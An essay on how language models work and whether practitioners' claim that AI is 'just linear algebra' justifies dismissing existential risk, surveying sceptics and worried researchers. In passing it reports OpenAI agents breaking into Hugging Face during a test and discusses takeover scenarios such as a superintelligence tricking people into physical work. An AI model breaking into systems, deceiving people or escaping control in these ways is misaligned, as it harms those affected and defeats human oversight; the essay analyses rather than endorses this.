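# Why some machine-learning practitioners dismiss AI as an existential threat, and whether "it is just linear algebra" is a good reason

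## What a language model computes, and what "existential threat" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is an existential threat if it could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. The people who build AI disagree about whether it could. One reason some of them give for dismissing the idea is that AI systems consist only of linear algebra, the mathematics of multiplying and adding grids of numbers, or only of statistics. The recent argument centres on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece.

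### One prediction, step by step

The algorithm for training and running a language model is short. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Karpathy, does both for a small model in a single 200-line Python file, and he regards everything beyond that as a matter of efficiency.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), "Hello", "world" and "!" become 7592, 2088 and 999. The model uses each number to look up the token's vector, a long list of numbers, in a large table. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), which gives pseudocode for the whole computation, the model then adds another vector for the token's position, so that word order is part of the input.

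The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. One is attention, which moves information between tokens. Multiplying a token's vector by three different matrices gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the current token's query by the key of each token so far gives a score for how much that token should count. Attention converts the scores into percentages and uses them as weights to average the value vectors. In the text "The kettle is on the", attention carries information about the kettle to the final position, where the model predicts the next token.

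The other part of the layer works on each token separately. It consists of two linear transformations with a nonlinear function between them (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). A linear transformation produces weighted sums. For example, with weights of 0.5 and −1, inputs of 1 and 2 give 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. A common nonlinear function then sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so −1.5 becomes 0. Because of such steps, the network is not strictly linear, even though most of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Modern transformers can have dozens or even hundreds of layers.

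After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication turns the final vector into a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A function with the name softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the formula, which for the score vᵢ of token i comes to:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … )

Suppose the vocabulary held only "stove", "table" and "floor", and their scores after "The kettle is on the" were 2, 1 and 0. Then exp(2) ≈ 7.389, exp(1) ≈ 2.718 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives about 67% for "stove", 24% for "table" and 9% for "floor". Only the gaps between scores matter, so a token that scores one point higher than another is always about 2.7 times as probable. A program then picks a token, usually at random in these proportions, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation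 for the next one.

### Where the weights come from

"Stove" scores 2 because of the entries in the matrices, which are the model's weights. The weights start as random numbers. Developers run a training program to adjust them rather than choosing the values themselves. The program compares the model's predictions with real text and changes the weights to make the real continuation more probable. This method is called gradient descent. For each weight, the program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, then moves the weight a little in that direction.

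If the real text in the kettle example continued with "table", the model gave the correct token a probability of 24%. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.41. The slope of the error with respect to each score is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct token, which gives 0.67 for "stove", −0.76 for "table" and 0.09 for "floor". Subtracting each slope from its score changes the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to about 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09, and raises the probability of "table" from 24% to 55%. Real training cannot set the scores directly. It passes the slopes back through all the layers to the weights, takes much smaller steps and averages over many examples at once.

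In this first stage, pre-training, developers train a leading model on billions or trillions of examples. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to produce useful text.

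Developers then train it further, in part by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human judgements of the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a project that trains models to operate computer programs, each task comes with a small program that inspects the state of the computer. It must return 0 at the starting point and 1 at a reference state in which the task is complete. If the task is to save a document under a new name, the program might look for the file. Training then makes the sequences of actions that earned a 1 more probable, so the instruction shapes the weights only as far as the check reflects it. Because a check can accept the reference solution and still misjudge other outcomes, the project has a separate stage for testing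 whether each check captures the instruction.

This training goes beyond imitating text, because people have to supply only a test of the result, not an example of the right steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the problem-solving behaviours that emerge as products of the model's interaction with its training environment, not as something anyone programmed.

So developers write the training procedure but not the behaviour the model learns. No line in Karpathy's file is about kettles or stoves, and the same 200 lines would produce a different model if it were trained on different documents. Developers still have a lot of influence, since they choose the data, the rewards and the tests, and can put filters around the finished product. But they cannot tell from their code what the model will do. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large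 language model* (2025) that its models learn their own strategies during training, and that it does not understand how they do most of what they do.

### From model to agent

A model that produces a paragraph and stops affects the world only through whoever reads it. Ordinary software, called scaffolding, can let the model act more directly by giving it a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a memory file or a command line. When the model outputs a command, the scaffolding executes it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, so the next prediction depends on the result of the last action. An agent is a model run in this loop until the task is complete or something breaks. Each pass through the model is still the calculation described above, ending in a list of probabilities.

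How much an agent can do depends on more than its model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a system's capability from its autonomy (how far it selects and carries out steps without human approval) and from its access to tools and permissions. A very capable model may be closely supervised while a mediocre one has access to an important system. The paper treats autonomy as a matter of engineering and deployment that doesn't imply consciousness. A person can catch an error in a chatbot's text before acting on it, but an agent may act on its error before anyone reviews it.

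### What makes a risk existential

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), the philosopher Bostrom classifies risks by scope, from a single person to all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable through endurable to crushing. A risk is existential if the harm would be crushing and would fall on all, or almost all, future generations, so a large catastrophe is not necessarily existential. Extinction would qualify, as would survival in a state that permanently rules out a good future. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

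Bostrom uses a comparison from Derek Parfit to show why permanence matters so much. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars is much larger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Someone who doubts his ranking can still accept that the two wars differ in kind, because only the first leaves survivors who could recover.

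Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same test to AI and count three outcomes as existential: the death of every human being, a collapse from which civilisation could never rebuild, and a permanent loss of human influence over where civilisation goes. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction, and a collapse lasting centuries would not be irreversible if the survivors could still rebuild. Anyone who argues that AI could destroy humanity therefore has a heavy burden of proof. They must explain why nobody would recover from, say, a wrecked world economy or power grid, even though people live far apart and in very different circumstances.

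Let C be the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q the probability that humanity, given such a catastrophe, avoids all three permanent outcomes. The existential risk from such catastrophes is then C × (1 − Q). With invented figures of 10% for C and 95% for Q, that risk is 0.5%. Someone can therefore consistently think that an AI catastrophe is quite likely and that extinction is very unlikely.

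The sum is incomplete, though, because permanent disempowerment might also happen without a catastrophe. People and institutions could hand over one decision after another to automated systems, each time for sensible reasons, until they had no realistic way to take them back. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls the sudden route "decisive" and the gradual one "accumulative". On this definition, delegation becomes existential only if people permanently lose the ability to reverse it, which is much harder to show than growing dependence.

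### Three claims, and who disputes them

"AI is an existential threat" can mean that today's systems could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, that their successors could, or that the problem deserves priority now over other uses of money and attention. People often argue against one of these claims and think they have refuted another.

There is comparatively little dispute about today's systems. The *International AI Safety Report*, based on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. Loss of control here means that AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The finding applies only to systems of that time, and the technology is changing fast. It is also compatible with the weaker claim that present systems are what Ord calls a risk factor, something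 that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes disagreement among its experts over the claim about successors. Some consider outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes the disagreement to differing expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The linear-algebra argument is unusually broad because, if it were sound, it would rule out a threat from every successor made of the same mathematics, however capable.

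Whether AI poses an existential threat is a separate question from how much priority to give that threat. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that building generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky until researchers make progress on misalignment, the problem of systems pursuing something other than what people intended. It still advises policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, arguing that generally intelligent systems are a long way off. That position is coherent, but it depends on a July 2025 judgement that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician, and that judgement needs updating as the agents change.

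An argument for prioritizing existential risk can also succeed when the probability is low. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 10⁸ lives. This result depends on giving possible future people the same weight as living ones, which many philosophers reject. But even if we count only the eight billion people now alive, a 1% chance of killing them all is an expected loss of 80 million lives. This arithmetic doesn't show that the risk is 1%, or that work done today would reduce it.

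Practitioners here are people who build, train or study machine-learning systems for a living, which excludes Bostrom. They disagree about the existential threat. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, has put the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10–20%. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, reputedly compared worrying about the subject to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), The Conversation asked five experts that question, and three answered no. Five people chosen by an editor cannot show how opinion divides across the field, which would take proper surveys, but their disagreement shows that knowing how the systems work does not settle the question.

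## The view that AI is only mathematics and therefore no threat

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. People now make a similar claim about AI. They say it is "just statistics", "just next-word prediction" or, as some respondents put it in a University College London survey of AI researchers, "just a software", and so could not threaten humanity's existence. Different speakers use "just" to deny different things.

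### The argument at its strongest

The fullest popular statement of this view is Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The essay describes AI as a computer program like any other, which "runs, takes input, processes, and generates output", and which people own and control as they do other technology. Andreessen helped write an early web browser, so he knows how software is built, but he now runs a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies.

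Marc Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" (quoted in AIwire, *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). A category error means giving a thing a property that things of its type cannot have, such as weight to a number. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of natural selection shaped them to, while AI has no such history and is "math – code – computers". He adds that a machine "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

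The toaster is the weakest part of this, since toasters don't write software or plan anything. The point about evolution is better, because it offers an account of where wants come from and a reason to think that a very capable machine might have none. With that included, a strong version of the linear-algebra argument would go roughly like this:

1. Everything a language model does is arithmetic of a known kind, on numbers that training has set.
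2. To end humanity on its own account, an AI system would have to form an aim opposed to people's, act on it without anyone asking, and find means that people could not foresee or block.
3. Arithmetic gives a system no aims and no initiative, and training on human text gives it no ideas beyond those in the text.
4. A larger model only does more of the same arithmetic.
5. So no system of this kind can end humanity on its own account, however large it is.

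In this form, the argument applies to future models as well as present ones, and it puts the burden of proof on those who consider AI a threat. Someone who can list every step from the tokenizer to the final probabilities may reasonably ask which step introduces the danger.

Practitioners who make the whole argument under their own names are hard to find. Warrier (2026), in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, interviewed one who comes close, the AI researcher Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. He described AI systems as essentially computer programs, which people could have switched off, and pointed to the "long set of decisions" that someone has to make before anything happens in the physical world. He also argued that there is no clear path from AI to extinction, but this is a separate objection that would apply equally to a machine made of living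 neurons. The best-known sceptics in the field, such as Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Gary Marcus, mostly argue on other grounds.

### Parrots and libraries

The objection that AI is "just next-word prediction" has a more scholarly history. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. Then the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus knows the words but has never come across a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

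A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means random but following probabilities, and the parrot is a language model, which stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning". The dangers are the energy used in training, the prejudices in text collected from the internet, and readers mistaking fluent output for the words of someone who means them. The paper isn't about extinction, so it is poor support for the claim that AI could not cause it, although people often use the phrase "stochastic parrots" to make that claim.

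Bender later addressed existential risk more directly in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They argue that people who fear an all-powerful AI and people who look forward to one make the same mistake of exaggerating what the technology is. The book grew out of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, in which they describe themselves as finding the worst of AI hype and puncturing it (Hanna and Bender 2025). Their case combines a theory of language, which holds that text generators mean nothing by the text they produce, with a criticism of the companies that sell them. A reader could accept the criticism and reject the theory.

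The psychologist Alison Gopnik and several colleagues give the most careful version of the claim that language models only recombine. One of them, the political scientist Henry Farrell, explains it in Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* In this view, a language model, like writing, print, libraries and internet search, helps people pass on what others have found out. Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argue that such models are poorly suited to the "inverse problem" of working out the structure of a new and changing world from the data that reach us. A small child works on that problem by pushing a cup off a table again and again, whereas a language model has only a fixed, compressed record of what people have written about cups. Farrell reports that people who hold this view are usually very sceptical that more data and computing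 power will produce real agents.

If Gopnik and her colleagues are right, language models could change societies as much as printing did without becoming a threat in their own right. But the limit they describe comes from the source of the models' data, not from their use of matrices. It would not apply to a robot that used the same arithmetic but learned from its own experiments, and it is less clear how far it applies to an agent that sees the results of its own commands. Farrell belongs to the camp he describes in his post, says he probably exaggerates the differences between camps, and leaves aside which is right.

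Newspaper versions leave out these qualifications. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a column in the Irish technology press, says that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind, memory or mental model of the world and so cannot decide anything. The columnist compares language models to the artist Brion Gysin's cut-up technique, in which a writer cuts up printed pages and rearranges the pieces. The column says that the hardware is only "adding up ones and zeros" and that any danger comes from the people who use it.

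### Four claims in one slogan

Someone who says that AI is only mathematics may mean that nothing mysterious goes on inside it, that it has no wants, that it only recombines its training data, or that it does nothing until someone runs it. A person can hold any one of these views without the others, and each would support a different conclusion.

If nothing mysterious happens inside a model, its output depends entirely on its weights, its input and the random draw that picks each token. Anyone with all three could reproduce the output with pencil and paper. That would rule out stories in which a computer wakes up through some process outside its program. It would also mean that researchers can in principle measure everything that happens in the model, which nobody can do with a human brain. As far as anyone knows, nothing mysterious does happen inside, but that does not mean people understand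 the models. Producing one token takes about two operations for each weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations. A person doing one a second without a break would need more than 6,000 years to calculate a single token, and still would not know why the model produced it.

If AI systems have no wants, they have no malice, fear or ambition, and every scenario in which a machine turns against its makers out of hatred or self-preservation is mistaken. People could still order such systems to do harm. The TechCentral.ie columnist accepts this, naming autonomous weapons and easier design of weapons of mass destruction as ways AI could contribute to humanity's end. The systems could also cause harm that nobody ordered. The columnist attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to a swarm of OpenAI's agents simulating thought and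 meeting very poor security, but still calls the result extremely bad.

Only the claim about recombination would limit what AI can do. If a model can return only what people have put into its training data, it cannot invent a weapon or strategy that no human has thought of, and it would pose only dangers that someone already knows about. How strict this limit is depends on the size of the pieces being recombined. A model that could only rearrange whole paragraphs would be very limited. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens, almost none of which have ever appeared anywhere, so being limited to recombining tokens is hardly a limit at all. The claim is reassuring only if it means that models recombine ideas people already have and cannot produce new ones. Whether that is true depends on what training achieves, which can't be determined from the list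 of operations in the program.

The remaining claim, that a model does nothing until someone runs it, is true, because the weights are just a file. Andreessen had this in mind when, as Fortune reported, he called AI a "technical development" that responds to prompts. If every action also waited for a person, people could veto anything an AI system did, and someone would be answerable each time. Chatbots come close to this. But an agent may take hundreds of steps after a person starts it, and people can then only interrupt it, which requires someone to be watching. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that people had started.

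The slogan persuades partly because it treats these four claims as one: that nothing mysterious goes on inside an AI system, that it wants nothing, that it has no new ideas, and that it sits idle until somebody uses it. Together they make AI sound like a harmless appliance. Only the first claim follows from the mathematics, and the other three need their own evidence.

### Why it appeals to people who do the work

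Some practitioners dismiss the threat partly because they are familiar with how AI systems are built. Most people know a language model through its answers, while practitioners also work with it as a file of weights and a program short enough to read in an afternoon. In 2017 the webcomic *xkcd* drew a machine-learning system as a "big pile of linear algebra" and suggested that if the answers are wrong, you stir the pile until they start to look right. Practitioners liked the joke because it resembles their work. They change a setting, run the training again, find that the result is worse and often never learn why. Someone who has just watched an agent keep repeating the same failed command may find it hard to take seriously the idea that AI could end humanity.

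This experience is real evidence about how unreliable the systems are, and outsiders who see only polished demonstrations lack it. But it is a flawed guide to the risk of extinction, because people who debug systems see failures much more often than successes, and they see only the failures of current systems.

Practitioners also have practical reasons for not treating a model as a person. In *Don’t Anthromorphise LLMs*, the software developer Russell Coker (2026) discusses a remark by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains part of the Linux operating system, about the automated bug reports its developers now receive. People naturally imagine that a person wrote a report. Someone who submits a correction to a program has spent time on it and has usually checked it, especially if it is their first. Coker's own first correction to Linux made more settings of a network card work. Linus Torvalds,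 the founder of Linux, rejected it because it would have broken some other hardware, but it was clear, easy to check and useful to some people. A reviewer can expect at least that much from a human who has made an effort. Text from a language model may look careful without the effort that used to guarantee a minimum of quality.

The ELIZA effect is the habit of attributing a mind to a computer program. It is named after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. ELIZA looked for a keyword in what the user typed, swapped "I" for "you" and put the rest of the sentence into a stock reply, so "I am unhappy" might bring back a question about how long the user had been unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

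Her reaction suggests that knowing how a program works doesn't break the habit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the name "linguistic pareidolia" for it, after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and notes that it persists even in people who know they are talking to a computer. For most of history only humans produced open-ended language that fitted the situation, and Descartes thought no machine ever could. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people therefore rely on the rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language comes from a mind, and now apply it where it may not hold.

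The best-known recent case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes the usual scientific response as a debunking explanation, which holds that such beliefs are poor evidence because people would form them whether or not the model was sentient. Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If, to use invented figures, people get a strong impression of a mind 95% of the time when there is one and 90% of the time when there isn't, the impression multiplies the odds of a mind by 95/90, or about 1.06. That would raise a probability of 1% only to about 1.05%. The same reasoning holds whenever the two percentages are close. It removes a bad reason for believing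 in a mind, but doesn't settle whether there is one. Lemoine's case also shows that practitioners can fall for the effect too.

Adrian de Wynter, an AI researcher at Microsoft, made the point by building a neural network out of goats in the computer game *Age of Empires II*. According to IBM's *A Microsoft researcher sent some goats on a mission* (2026), he used the game's map editor to build logic gates, the simple switches from which engineers make computers. A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. When a gate operates, the game removes the input goats and puts a new one in the output lane. De Wynter connected these gates to form the network, then described the goats in the terms researchers use for language models, calling them cooperative and "agentic".

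He had a serious complaint behind the joke. Of the hundreds of computer-science papers he peer-reviewed over two years, 57% assumed that language models have human-like traits before running any experiment. Among the papers that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that the models have them. De Wynter suspects that researchers find these traits because they assume them. The percentages alone can't prove that, because we would also expect a high rate of positive findings if some of the traits were real. His advice to be careful with words such as "intention" and "reasoning" is good in either case, and people who talk about linear algebra are often more careful with such words than those they mock. But he offered the goats as a criticism of loose language about minds, not as an argument about extinction.

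### Laughter in the laboratories

In September 2026 the engineer Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and former colleagues backed him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who works there on the supervision of advanced models, added that senior employees are generally more worried than others. Both men understand the mathematics as well as any sceptic does. However, Anthropic attracts people with such worries, and Marks was giving his impression of his colleagues' views rather than counting them.

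The BBC asked people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind for their reactions, and some answered with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, includes their reasons. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Coxon had mentioned agents that make and use biological weapons without explaining how they would do this. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

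None of these reasons is about linear algebra. The former OpenAI employee asks for a mechanism and Fraser asks for evidence. Both requests could in principle be met, but neither a mechanism nor evidence would persuade someone who thinks that mathematics cannot be dangerous. Fraser's remark also leaves more room for agreement than the laughter suggests. Fraser denies that lethal goals are inevitable, and Hubinger, whose figure is somewhat above 10%, doesn't claim that they are.

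Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a company that researches AI safety, gave the BBC a more ordinary explanation for the jokes. He said people in the industry have been hearing for many years that AI could cause extinction. He also said experts hold more nuanced views than the argument over extinction suggests, and listed risks he does want to prevent, such as users and hackers getting around a model's safety restrictions. A handful of interviews is too few to tell how common such jokes are.

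Distrust of the companies is another motive. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) describes the extinction story as one the AI industry itself has imposed on everyone else. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that such warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Warning that a product might end the world can work as an advertisement, because it implies that the product is powerful. Coxon denied that this explains what he heard at Anthropic. He said that senior people tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private, a claim that outsiders have no way to check.

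Bender also objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. This objection is about priorities, and it could be right even if the danger of extinction were real.

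## Sceptical arguments that do not depend on the mathematics

Most prominent sceptics in machine learning would hold the same opinion if AI did not run on matrices. They doubt that the current technology can reach human-level intelligence, that anyone has described a way for it to kill everybody, or that people would let it happen. Some also think that talk of extinction is itself harmful and that the people who spread it gain from it.

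### The wrong technology

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks, and that he is not worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity.

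LeCun's main technical reason, which he gave in a Paris lecture in September 2026, is that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). They learn to predict text, and he thinks this leaves them with no understanding of the physical world. In his view, a more capable system would need a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that lets it anticipate what will happen next. His proposed design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every detail. For a video of a glass sliding off a table, that might be "the glass breaks" rather than the colour of each pixel.

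LeCun also argues that only an AI more intelligent than humans could cause the disasters people fear, so language models cannot cause them if they cannot become that intelligent. But he told the same audience that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge eventually, though not within three years. His company, AMI Labs, wants to build world models, which he considers the better route, and Alliancy remarks that these would then seem to be the systems to worry about. His argument about language models is therefore a reason to expect the danger later, but it does not rule it out.

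For later systems, LeCun relies on gradual progress and good engineering. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, he said that AI advances step by step in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Aviation is a good precedent for how safe a dangerous technology can become, but engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, which works only if people are still able to learn from each failure.

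LeCun said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. That exception weakens his case, because companies use software to build AI and intruders use it to break into computers. A system that understood little about the physical world could still be dangerous if it were good enough at software, and nobody has established how much of that understanding it would need.

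The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts a different step, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems without human help. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Klainerman (2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that such results, even if correct, don't show that AI can sustain its own improvement. Some systems already modify their own software and keep the changes that score better on programming tests, but they work towards targets that people have set. Klainerman asks what target would have led a program to invent calculus, or to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many of a cell's components but can't yet get them to sustain one another.

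AI research may be an easier case than physics, however, because it has measurable targets, such as a lower prediction error or a faster training program, and an improvement on them counts even without a new concept. Klainerman forecasts that big advances will still need human ideas for the foreseeable future. He may be right, but he also reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields Medal winner, expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years.

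### No route to extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Andrew Ng (2023) replied a week later in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers. He accepted that AI brings bias, inaccurate answers, job losses and concentrated power, but he could not see how it posed any meaningful risk of extinction. He respected several of the signatories, so he promised to talk to people who did see a risk and to keep an open mind.

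Failing to see a path is weak evidence that none exists, unless we would expect to see one if it did. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a stronger demand. She said in a September 2026 CNN article carried by Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that people can prove or disprove them. Otherwise they resemble religious arguments. If someone predicts that AI will kill everyone by means nobody can imagine, refuting individual scenarios never counts against the prediction.

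Khlaaf also examined the scenario in which AI takes control of nuclear weapons. She pointed out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a USB drive. This example supports both sides, because the isolation was an obstacle but the worm still got past it through physical access.

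Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told CNN that a design for a biological weapon is a long way from a working one. The physical steps, he said, have to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake can ruin everything. He added that instructions for chemical weapons are already public, but laws, police and controls on supplies keep such weapons rare.

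Xing's point is stronger for a single attempt than for repeated ones. If a plan needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan works about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Someone who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though. The same missing skill may spoil all of them, and each failure gives the authorities another chance to notice. So the physical difficulty matters most while attempts are slow, expensive and visible.

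Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI's development, answered that a much more intelligent system could trick a person into doing the physical work. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further and rejected the demand for details. He worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and develop technology more advanced than ours, and on this view people should not expect to be able to list what it would do.

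Chess makes the idea plausible. The Elo rating system predicts a player's average score per game, with a draw counting as half, from the gap d between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 800 points higher than their opponent should score about 0.99 per game, so we can be almost sure who will win without being able to predict any of the moves.

But confidence that the stronger chess player will win comes from the record of past games, and no such record exists for contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Chess also gives a stronger player room to win, which not every game does. In noughts and crosses, even the best player cannot beat a careful child. Whether killing everyone on Earth is more like chess or noughts and crosses depends on materials, time and human defences, details that Soares sets aside. Xing called the appeal to an unfathomable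 intelligence "handwaving", acceptable in a debate but not as a basis for law.

Researchers can test smaller versions of the claim, such as whether more capable systems more often get past defences that their designers thought complete. A positive result would support Soares but wouldn't show that the pattern extends to extinction. His reply explains why the lack of a specific path to disaster doesn't prove safety, but it gives no independent reason to expect disaster.

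Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, yet he puts extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he says he can't rule it out but that the fear comes mainly from science fiction. But unlike an alien landing, superintelligence is something several companies are openly spending money to bring about.

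With no agreed path to catastrophe to analyse, forecasts of the risk vary enormously. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) discusses two studies with the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. In one, nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In the other, 89 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%. The questions differ in date and outcome, which explains some of the gap. Véliz finds the lower figure more credible, but concludes from the spread that "we are clueless". If she is right, there is also little basis for being certain that the risk is negligible.

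### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced but think people can stay in control of it. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but are "normal" technologies in the essay's sense. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into applications and getting people to adopt them, which take different lengths of time. A company can release a new model within months, but a hospital that wanted the model to prescribe drugs would have to test it, settle who is liable for mistakes and change how its staff work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, during which more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

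They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand failures and recover. They argue that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They present this outcome as the middle of the range they expect and attach no probabilities to it.

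The essay does not depend on models ceasing to improve. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who came round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood that view. Narayanan has since been clearer about what would change his mind. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, published on AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement.

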